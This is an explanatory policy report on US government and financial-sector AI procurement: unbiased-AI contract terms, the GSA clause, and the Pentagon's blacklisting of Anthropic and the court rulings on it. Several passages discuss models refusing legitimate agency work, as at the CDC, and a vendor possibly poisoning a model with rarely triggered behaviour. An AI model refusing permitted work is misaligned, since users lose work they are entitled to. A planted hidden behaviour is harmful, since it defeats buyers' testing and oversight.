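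The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. If two doctors disagree about a claimant's back injury, a summary that reports only one doctor's opinion arguably violates this principle.

The second is ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

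The wording of the second principle gives developers a lot of discretion. It does not define "dogma." It prohibits intentional slant, so a model that picked up a political lean from its training data might not violate that part of the rule. A developer could also argue that it may build in a political judgment if it publishes the instruction where users can easily find it.

The memo applies to every language model an agency buys, for any use except in national security systems. Agencies may decide whether truth-seeking or neutrality matters more for a given use. In one of the memo's examples, a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking is likely to be more relevant, as it is for a tool that summarizes medical files.

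Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

| Item | What the benefits agency could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Whether the developer permits the model's use in benefits decisions |
| Model, system or data card | How the developer trained the model, which risks it found, and how the model scored on standard tests |
| User resources, such as tutorials | How caseworkers should use the tool |
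| A way to send feedback | Where to report an answer that violates the principles; an email inbox is enough |

Most large developers already publish the first three, so a vendor can meet the minimum without running new tests. An agency that wants more may request the vendor's bias tests and methods, the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output its filters block, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The memo discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

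### How anyone would verify neutrality

The memo requires agencies to get enough information to determine whether a model complies, but not to test the model themselves. Agencies need to add the new terms to an existing contract only where practicable, and before they extend it. Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinizing existing contracts too little.

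The memo mentions one test that an agency could run on its own, using pairs of prompts on political topics. The agency might ask for a speech supporting one party's tax bill and another supporting the rival bill, then have reviewers judge which request got the better answer. If the agency tests 100 pairs, the model has no slant, and the judgments are independent, there is only about a 3.5 percent chance that either side will win 61 or more. A result of 70 to 30 would therefore be good evidence of a slant, if the reviewers are not slanted themselves.

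Finding a slant in the test would still not show that the developer intended it. Neutrality and truthfulness can also conflict. If one party's claim about a tax bill is false, a model that treats both parties' claims equally is neutral but not truthful. The test therefore works best for requests such as speeches and summaries of each side's arguments, where the model doesn't have to decide who is right.

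If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency should be able to end the contract. To support this, the memo has agencies label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The Department of Energy (2026) guidance, which is mandatory for its contracting officers, is dated about two months after that deadline. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

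### Two drafts of the GSA clause

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, and a much revised version on June 17. The table compares the two. The March text comes from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). For the June text, the table relies on descriptions by two law firms, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

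| Provision | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts where a language model processes government data, except models that are incidental or embedded in common commercial products |
| **Government's license** | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes and scope of work in the contract |
| **Refusals** | The system may not refuse because of the vendor's discretionary policies | Rule removed |
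| **Foreign AI** | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximize use of models under US control; incidental foreign components allowed |
| **Contractor's own content** | No separate category | "Background Data", which the contractor keeps |
| **Suppliers** | Contractor answers for all of them | Four types of supplier, each with its own terms |
| **Unbiased AI principles** | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Contractor must ensure compliance |
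| **Model changes** | Reasonable effort to give 30 days' access to a major new version before it replaces the old one, or 15 days for a minor one | 30 days' notice before a planned change of model or supplier; reasonable efforts for new versions |
| **Government's own tests** | At any time, with no duty to reveal them | The same, but the government must explain its basis if it acts against the contractor for bias |
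| **Cost of removing the system after termination for bias** | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Contractor pays only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice, up to a cap |
| **Trade secrets** | No express protection | No duty to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets |

Both drafts gave the government ownership of its data and prohibited vendors from training their models on it. Both also required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours, and to report within seven days any change they identified that made the model materially more biased, less truthful or less safe.

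The ban on refusals was the most consequential term in the March draft. It covered filters and usage policies but not refusals learned in training, because it did not require vendors to retrain their models. A reasonable argument for the ban was that disability files describe overdoses, suicide attempts and abuse, and a caseworker should be able to get a summary without being blocked by a commercial filter. But the same filters stop people from misusing a model, and many harmful uses are lawful. Combined with the broad license, the ban would have stopped vendors from limiting lawful uses, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

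Contractors immediately objected to the license, the broad scope and the ban on foreign components, which also covered open-source software and published research. They also disliked GSA's plan to introduce the terms through a routine update to its schedule contracts instead of formal rulemaking. GSA extended the comment period, then published the June draft in the Federal Register.

### Objections to the June draft

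PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but said the duties to impose terms on suppliers were still unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

The most detailed criticism is in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, argued that no current model could meet the requirement that it "must be truthful", because they all sometimes make factual errors. It also argued that "neutral" and "ideological dogmas" could not be tested objectively, and that a contractor using someone else's model could be punished for behavior it could not change.

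The first objection is right. An assistant that leaves a decisive report out of 0.5 percent of its summaries might still outperform the caseworkers, but its vendor would have violated the June draft on the first day. An agency would then have had to ignore the rule or enforce it selectively, and selective enforcement is especially dangerous for a rule about political content.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other civil society groups shared the concern about neutrality and wrote to GSA about it. Unlike the contractors, they worried that officials could use vague terms to push a political agenda.

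### What took effect in October

GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6. Formal rulemaking had not yet taken place as of late November, so vendors must comply with the clause now, but it may change.

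Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the policy drops the requirement to be truthful and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. A contractor can prove that it made an effort, for example, with test results and a record of what it changed because of them.

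Most of the wording on neutrality is also gone, but the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend its use at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told FedScoop that an official could still try to coerce a vendor, although the shorter text gives less opportunity to do so. The OMB memo also remains in force, so an agency that buys through GSA must still include terms on both principles and may have to write some of them itself.

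The final clause covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, while the June draft exempted models embedded in products like word processors. A contractor's internal use of AI is generally exempt if the government neither receives nor uses the tool.

GSA also dropped the four types of supplier. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not who made the model, and contractors must now pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The terms on foreign control exempt suppliers of fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public, but not suppliers of models for which only the weights are public.

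### A small reseller

Suppose a company with 12 employees sells the benefits agency a tool that drafts letters to claimants in plain English. The tool sends each draft to a frontier model, which the company uses under the lab's standard online agreement. Assume that the service has the necessary clearance and that the agency buys it through a GSA contract. The company would have to make promises like these, which come from the June draft and the October clause:

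| Promise | What the reseller controls | What depends on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agency's data out of training | Its own use of the letters | Whether the lab's terms rule out training, as many business agreements do |
| Delete the data when the contract ends | Its own database | Copies on the lab's servers and backups |
| Let the agency export its data | The letters and their history | Very little |
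| Report material violations within 72 hours | Violations it knows about | Whether the lab tells it about others |
| Make reasonable efforts at accuracy | Instructions, links to sources, checks on sample letters | The model itself |
| Report within seven days a change that makes answers materially worse | Retesting the same letters every week | Any warning before the change |
| Explain how the model was tested for bias | Its own tests and the lab's published ones | Unpublished results and methods |

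The reseller can keep its promise about exports almost entirely by itself. It can also keep its promise about accuracy, because that clause requires only reasonable efforts. It can't guarantee deletion or a full account of the bias tests.

The final clause overrides conflicting online agreements, but this helps only the agency. The lab never signed the government contract, so its own agreement still governs what it owes the reseller. If the reseller promises the agency deletion within a day and the lab keeps backups for a month, the reseller, not the lab, is in breach.

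The clause probably treats the lab as a subcontractor, since the lab supplies a service for the contract and handles government data. The reseller would then have to show that the lab complies, and Wiley lists three kinds of proof: terms that the lab accepts, signed statements from the lab, and records of the reseller's own checks. Wiley doesn't explain whether a contractor needs all three. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that the major model providers don't negotiate their standard terms or sign such statements for individual customers. The reseller should therefore ask the contracting officer in writing, before bidding, whether records of its own checks are enough.

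The financial risk is limited but serious for a small firm. If the agency ended a $200,000 order for cause, the reseller could owe up to 25 percent of the order, or $50,000, toward the cost of removing the tool. The reseller is unlikely to recover that money under the lab's standard agreement.

The reseller could reduce its dependence by running an open-weight model itself on certified infrastructure. It would then control deletion and the timing of updates, but its letters might be worse, and it would still know only what the developer had published about training and bias tests.

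The coalition proposed a better solution, in which GSA would negotiate terms with the frontier labs once and publish a list of the labs that accepted. GSA has bargaining power that a company with 12 employees lacks, and hundreds of resellers would no longer each need to ask the same labs to sign. Without such a list, the clause favors large contractors, which can negotiate with a lab or build their own models.

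### Terms a buyer can add

The GSA clause doesn't cover purchases outside GSA's contracts, and its seven-day notice applies only when an answer gets materially worse. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the way the clause combines notice of a new model with early access to it and the right to test it. The benefits agency, or any other buyer, could ask for more specific terms:

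- Notice 30 days before the vendor changes the model, its standing instructions or its filters, even if the vendor considers the change minor.
- Access to the old and new models side by side during those 30 days, so that the agency can rerun its acceptance test.
- Disclosure within a week when the vendor learns of a pattern of false, biased or manipulated answers, even if no data has leaked.
- Disclosure of serious incidents in the vendor's own tests of the model, such as the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's models.
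- The vendor's test results for the exact version on offer, including the failures, and any government test results it may share.
- Permission to run automated tests on the live service and share the results with other agencies.
- A maximum failure rate, measured on the agency's own files, and the right to leave without a penalty if the assistant exceeds it.

Large vendors will probably resist the last term most, because they don't control how an agency uses the model. A buyer with little bargaining power should ask first for side-by-side access to the old and new models. This places little burden on the vendor if other customers are still using the old model, and it lets the buyer find many problems without relying on the vendor to report them.

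## Who decides what a cleared model may be used for

A contract can also limit the customer. AI vendors forbid some uses in their terms and train their models to refuse some requests, and a government buyer may want more or fewer of these limits. The benefits agency might require its vendor to stop the assistant from recommending decisions, because the ATO covers only summaries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the opposite problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of the agency's prompts in 2025. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission.

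In 2026 the Defense Department decided that AI vendors must allow every lawful use. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military systems despite its clearances. Two courts have disagreed about whether the department had the right to do this.

### Use limits, refusals and reliability

The word "guardrails" can refer to at least three things, which work differently and need different remedies.

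| | What it is | What happens when a user reaches it | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use limit** | A contract term, such as a ban on mass surveillance | The model may do the task anyway, but the customer has broken the contract | Renegotiate |
| **Trained refusal** | A tendency to decline certain requests, learned in training | The model declines, sometimes when the request is legitimate | Get a version trained to refuse less |
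| **Reliability limit** | A task the model can't do well enough | The model tries and may get it wrong | Improve the model, or have people check its work |

Vendors also put filters around their models. A blocked request looks to a user much like a refusal by the model, but a vendor can remove a filter without retraining the model.

Suppose the medical board's vendor agrees that the board may use its assistant for any lawful purpose. That agreement would remove only the vendor's limits on use. The assistant might still refuse to summarize a file that describes a suicide attempt in detail, or omit a decisive report from a summary.

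Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, relied mainly on use limits for the two disputed purposes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, those limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

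### The lawful-use policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a strategy memorandum on January 9, 2026, that the department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

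The policy covers office tools as well as weapons. If the medical board's vendor prohibited customers from deciding medical cases without a human reviewer, the new language would override that prohibition. The board could still impose the same rule on itself, and its authorizing official could write it into the ATO. Defense One (2026) explains that under this language a military use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general.

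The memorandum addresses use limits directly and also bans "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. That ban could cover some trained behavior, but the memorandum doesn't define the term or mention other refusals. It does little about reliability. Hegseth wanted vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and listed ATOs and testing among the areas where the department must remove obstacles.

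### How the dispute unfolded

Until 2026 Anthropic was in good standing with the department. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The company had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude was approved for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 data. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for defense customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

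In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

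Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

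In a social media post the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

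Civilian agencies reacted within hours. GSA told agencies that same Friday that it was suspending all Anthropic models on USAi, its testing platform. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude for Government the following Tuesday. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. None of these agencies had found a security flaw in Claude. An agency that depends on a single model should therefore have a second one tested and ready, however strong the first one's clearance.

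Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment behind it, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

### What the designation does

Clearance depends on how well a service protects data, but a supply-chain-risk designation is a judgment about the supplier. The department can therefore exclude a company whose encryption, logging and staff vetting are all in order.

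Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. The law defines the risk as that of "an adversary" sabotaging a national security system, maliciously introducing unwanted functions or otherwise subverting it. To use this law, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. The secretary may then exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. The law doesn't extend to other agencies or to a contractor's unrelated business.

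The newer law, from 2018, gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief to that court that the two designations rest on separate legal authority. The company therefore had to sue in two places, and winning in one did not end its exclusion.

The designation also affects contractors whose products contain a model from the excluded company. On March 5 the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. A mission owner may not know which model a contractor's product uses, so recording the model in the ATO is worthwhile.

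### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation under the older law. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict.

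Lin issued a final ruling on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 on September 25.

| | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
| **Did Anthropic pose the kind of risk the law covers?** | No. The law is aimed at covert sabotage, and the government had no articulable reason to expect any | Yes. The department had "ample support" for its conclusion |
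| **Did the government punish speech?** | Yes. Its own statements tied the penalties to Anthropic's public criticism | No. It acted over a contract term that it considered essential |
| **Did Anthropic get a fair hearing?** | No. It had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes. It got prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| **Result** | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

Much of Lin's ruling concerns what Anthropic can do to a model after delivering it. Michael's four-page risk assessment warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but the evidence showed that it couldn't. A deployed model doesn't change, Anthropic has no access to it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a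 future model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only the claim that the government could no longer trust Anthropic.

Lin also found procedural faults. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a less intrusive measure.

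Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, was more concerned about how Claude behaves by design. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority accepted a vendor's influence over its own model as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

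The majority's concern holds even without remote access, because a model can refuse in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company intervening. But that concern is about trained refusals, and Anthropic's two exceptions were use limits. Giving up both would not have changed which prompts Claude refused. The CDC case, the only refusal incident Lin describes, involved the commercial model rather than the one built for national security work.

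Lin's confidence in the department's testing is also questionable. Tests on a few hundred realistic prompts can show how often a model refuses ordinary tasks, but they would probably miss behavior deliberately planted to appear only in rare circumstances. Fortune (2026) reports that the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them. If the lawyers are right, the department has the same problem with every model on GenAI.mil. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing, the government's lawyer cited a "very real prospect of new red lines" and an increasingly hostile tone in the negotiations as reasons for singling out Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

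Other vendors can't tell how far the D.C. Circuit's reasoning extends. Every developer influences its model through training, and most models refuse something. On a narrow reading, a company runs this risk only if it also insists on a contract term that the department rejects. On a broad reading, a company could run it just because its model refuses too many lawful requests.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. For now, the designation under the 2018 law prevents both the Defense Department and its contractors from installing Claude on the department's systems. Civilian agencies may use Claude because Judge Lin blocked the president's ban. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal her ruling. Since the two courts also disagree about free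 speech and fair process, a victory for Anthropic on one statute might not settle the dispute.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI had accepted the department's standard before the department's dispute with Anthropic led to a break between them. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published on February 9, OpenAI says its models there have safeguards "at the model and platform level" while "supporting all lawful uses". The company describes a custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified work that runs in authorized government cloud infrastructure. The department's data stays in that environment, and OpenAI doesn't use it to train its public or commercial models.

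OpenAI gave up use limits on this platform but kept some safeguards in the model and the software around it. The announcement doesn't list what those safeguards block. A military office should therefore test ChatGPT on its own tasks, because the model may refuse uses that the contract allows. OpenAI's data protections don't restrict what the department does with the answers.

OpenAI announced another agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information later published. His comment is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work, because he was criticizing a rival on the day his own company lost its government business.

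Google and OpenAI signed the May agreements, which allow "lawful operational use" of models on classified networks. That term defines what the department may do with a model, but not which requests the model will refuse. Some protections, such as the IL6 rule on cleared staff, come from the clearance rather than the agreements.

The department also wanted more suppliers. According to DefenseScoop, Michael said it had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having several suppliers helps the department if a model refuses a task or a vendor withdraws. It also weakens any single vendor's use limits, because the department can take the task to a competitor.

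### Who should decide

The case for letting the government decide starts with accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no such power over a software company. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. The second argument is practical. If eight vendors each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to know which model allowed what, and might have to ask a company to interpret its terms when there were only minutes to act. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

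Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. But Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The two sides therefore mainly disagree about whether the government may also stop its contractors from using the company's products in military systems.

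The case for letting vendors set limits is strongest when it is based on reliability. A developer has usually tested its model more than any customer has, and knows of failures that a buyer might discover only in use. Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave, not from second-guessing military expertise. An aircraft manufacturer likewise tells the air force how much weight a wing can carry, but it can support that limit with measurements. A vendor that says its model is too unreliable for autonomous weapons should be prepared to show the department the model's error rates, and should lift the limit if a later model performs well enough.

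Anthropic's limit on surveillance is harder to defend as technical advice. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, which is a reliability concern. But the company's main objection is about what a government should be allowed to do to its own citizens, and it would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. Like any supplier, the company can refuse to take part on moral grounds, but its technical knowledge gives it no special authority on that question.

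There is good reason for Congress to decide what a cleared model may be used for. If Amodei is right that surveillance law is out of date, "any lawful use" permits things that legislators never considered, and one company's contract can't prevent them for long. A statute would bind the department whichever model it used, and vendors would not have to choose between their principles and their largest customer. But Congress is slow, "mass surveillance" is hard to define, and outsiders can't easily check whether a classified program complies with the rule.

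Congress could require the department to measure a model's error rate for each type of weapon before using the model without human control, and to repeat the test when the model changes. This would be better than setting reliability limits in statute, because models change every few months and a limit that is sensible for one could be obsolete by the time the law took effect. Congress would need to do less about refusals, since the department could require vendors to disclose what they have trained a model to refuse, and then test the model on the department's own tasks before relying on it.

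## What banks and insurers require of AI suppliers

A bank doesn't need government clearance to use a frontier model, but its supervisors hold it responsible for whatever it buys. When New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) issued guidance on vendors in October 2025, its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said firms are "still ultimately accountable for protecting consumers and managing risk" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

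Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to read mortgage applications and draft memos for loan officers. If the assistant misreads a payslip and the bank rejects a family that qualified, the regulator will question the bank, not the AI lab that supplied the assistant. The bank can put pressure on the lab only by adding conditions to the contract or by buying from another supplier.

### Law, guidance and habit

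Vendors often hear that regulators require a condition when it is only the bank's preference. The main sources of these conditions vary widely in how binding they are.

| Source | Force | Effect on the purchase of a closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Law | The contract must contain certain terms |
| New York cybersecurity regulation (Part 500) | Law for firms that DFS regulates | The firm needs a written vendor policy, due diligence and periodic assessments |
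| US interagency guidance on third parties (2023) | Supervisory guidance | Covers the model like any other purchased service |
| US guidance on model risk (2026) | Supervisory guidance | Excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Framework for examiners of national banks (2026) | Internal aid for examiners | Suggests what examiners may ask |
| State insurance commissioners' model bulletin (2023) | Guidance on existing insurance law | The insurer should seek audit rights where it can get them |
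| Questionnaires, SOC 2 reports, ISO 42001 certificates | Market habit | Supply most of the evidence the buyer sees |

### US model risk guidance

From 2011 to 2026, the main US guidance on banks' use of models was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In it, the agencies asked banks to have independent experts validate their models, including those they bought. Suppliers also relied on SR 11-7, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so a vendor may still offer a bank documents written to fit it.

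On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers the statistical model that estimates whether the mortgage applicant will default, but not the assistant that writes the memo, although the assistant is much harder to check.

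Despite the exclusion, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, tools like the assistant remain subject to the general risk-management expectations for banks. SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers, but the agencies can act against a bank whose poor management of a model is unsafe or breaks the law.

In April the agencies also planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

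The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which the government now calls "Super Intelligence", and includes vendor risk among its 16 components (OCC, 2026). The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most large banks probably will anyway, because it is the best available guide to what examiners will ask.

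*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators were already asking about AI in routine examinations by June. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that US regulators were asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have their own questions, documents and risk tiers. A bank that can't answer an examiner's question will forward it to the vendor, whether or not any rule requires the vendor to answer.

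### Third-party guidance and New York's rules

The US agencies' 2023 guidance on third parties matters more for a purchased frontier model. It covers the whole relationship with a vendor, from planning, due diligence and contracting through monitoring to termination. The consultancy Tyche Consulting says it still applies to models that a bank uses through a vendor, and the OCC's website still linked to it in November 2026. Under the guidance, if a vendor won't provide information, the bank should document what is missing, assess the resulting risk and look for another way to reduce it. A bank can use this process to justify buying a model without seeing its training data.

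New York's Part 500 is binding on insurers as well as banks. Inside Privacy's *NYDFS Publishes Industry Guidance on Managing Cyber Risks* lists the regulation's rules on vendors, which cover written policies, due diligence, contractual requirements and periodic assessments. The October 2025 guidance adds no new duties but recommends contract terms, including clauses on acceptable uses of AI and on whether the vendor may train models on the firm's data (Orrick, 2025).

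Amendments to New York's RAISE Act also let DFS make and enforce rules on how large frontier developers govern risk, even if its cybersecurity regulation doesn't cover them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). DFS could then ask a lab directly for information the lab has refused to give a bank.

Insurers face similar expectations from their own supervisors. More than 20 states have adopted a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners published in 2023. Under the bulletin, insurers should make sure that decisions supported by a vendor's AI meet the legal standards that apply to their own decisions. "Where appropriate and available", their contracts should provide for audits and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The word "available" allows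 for cases where a small insurer can't get these terms from a large lab.

### Europe's compulsory contract terms

DORA has applied since January 2025. Its definition of a technology provider includes any outside company that supplies cloud computing, software or data analytics to a financial firm, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* A lab that sells its model directly to a European bank is therefore covered. Article 30 sets the contract terms, which are stricter if the service supports a "critical or important" function.

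| Subject | Every contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | The vendor cooperates with the authorities | The bank, its appointed auditor and the authorities may inspect the vendor without restriction |
| **Incidents** | The vendor helps, free or at a price agreed beforehand | The vendor has tested contingency plans and takes part in the bank's advanced penetration tests |
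| **Performance** | Service levels | Precise targets, and notice of developments that could affect them |
| **Exit** | Termination rights, and return of the data in an accessible format | A transition period during which the vendor keeps providing the service |

These terms work better for a data center than for a model. An auditor can visit the building, examine the access logs and check that backups work. But Article 30 doesn't mention training data or weights, and a lab would surely argue that a right to inspect the service doesn't extend to how it built the model. The act also allows the parties to agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights.

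Leaving an AI supplier is also difficult because the bank can take its files and instructions but not the model, and another model may respond differently to the same instructions. A workable exit plan therefore names a second model that the bank has already tested. In February 2026, US civilian agencies that relied on Claude learned that they might need a replacement at short notice.

The EU also supervises some technology providers directly. In November 2025 the European financial authorities named the first 19 "critical" providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among them. The authorities worked from financial firms' registers of their contracts (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). A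 lab that banks mostly reach through Amazon or Microsoft may therefore look less important than it is.

Supervisors can still reach such a lab indirectly. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) suggests that they may look at subcontractors by assessing how the critical providers handle subcontracting. But PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the initial staff at only about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each provider. It also notes that financial firms' own responsibility doesn't change, so a bank that buys a model from a designated cloud provider still has to do its own checks.

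### Inventory and risk tier

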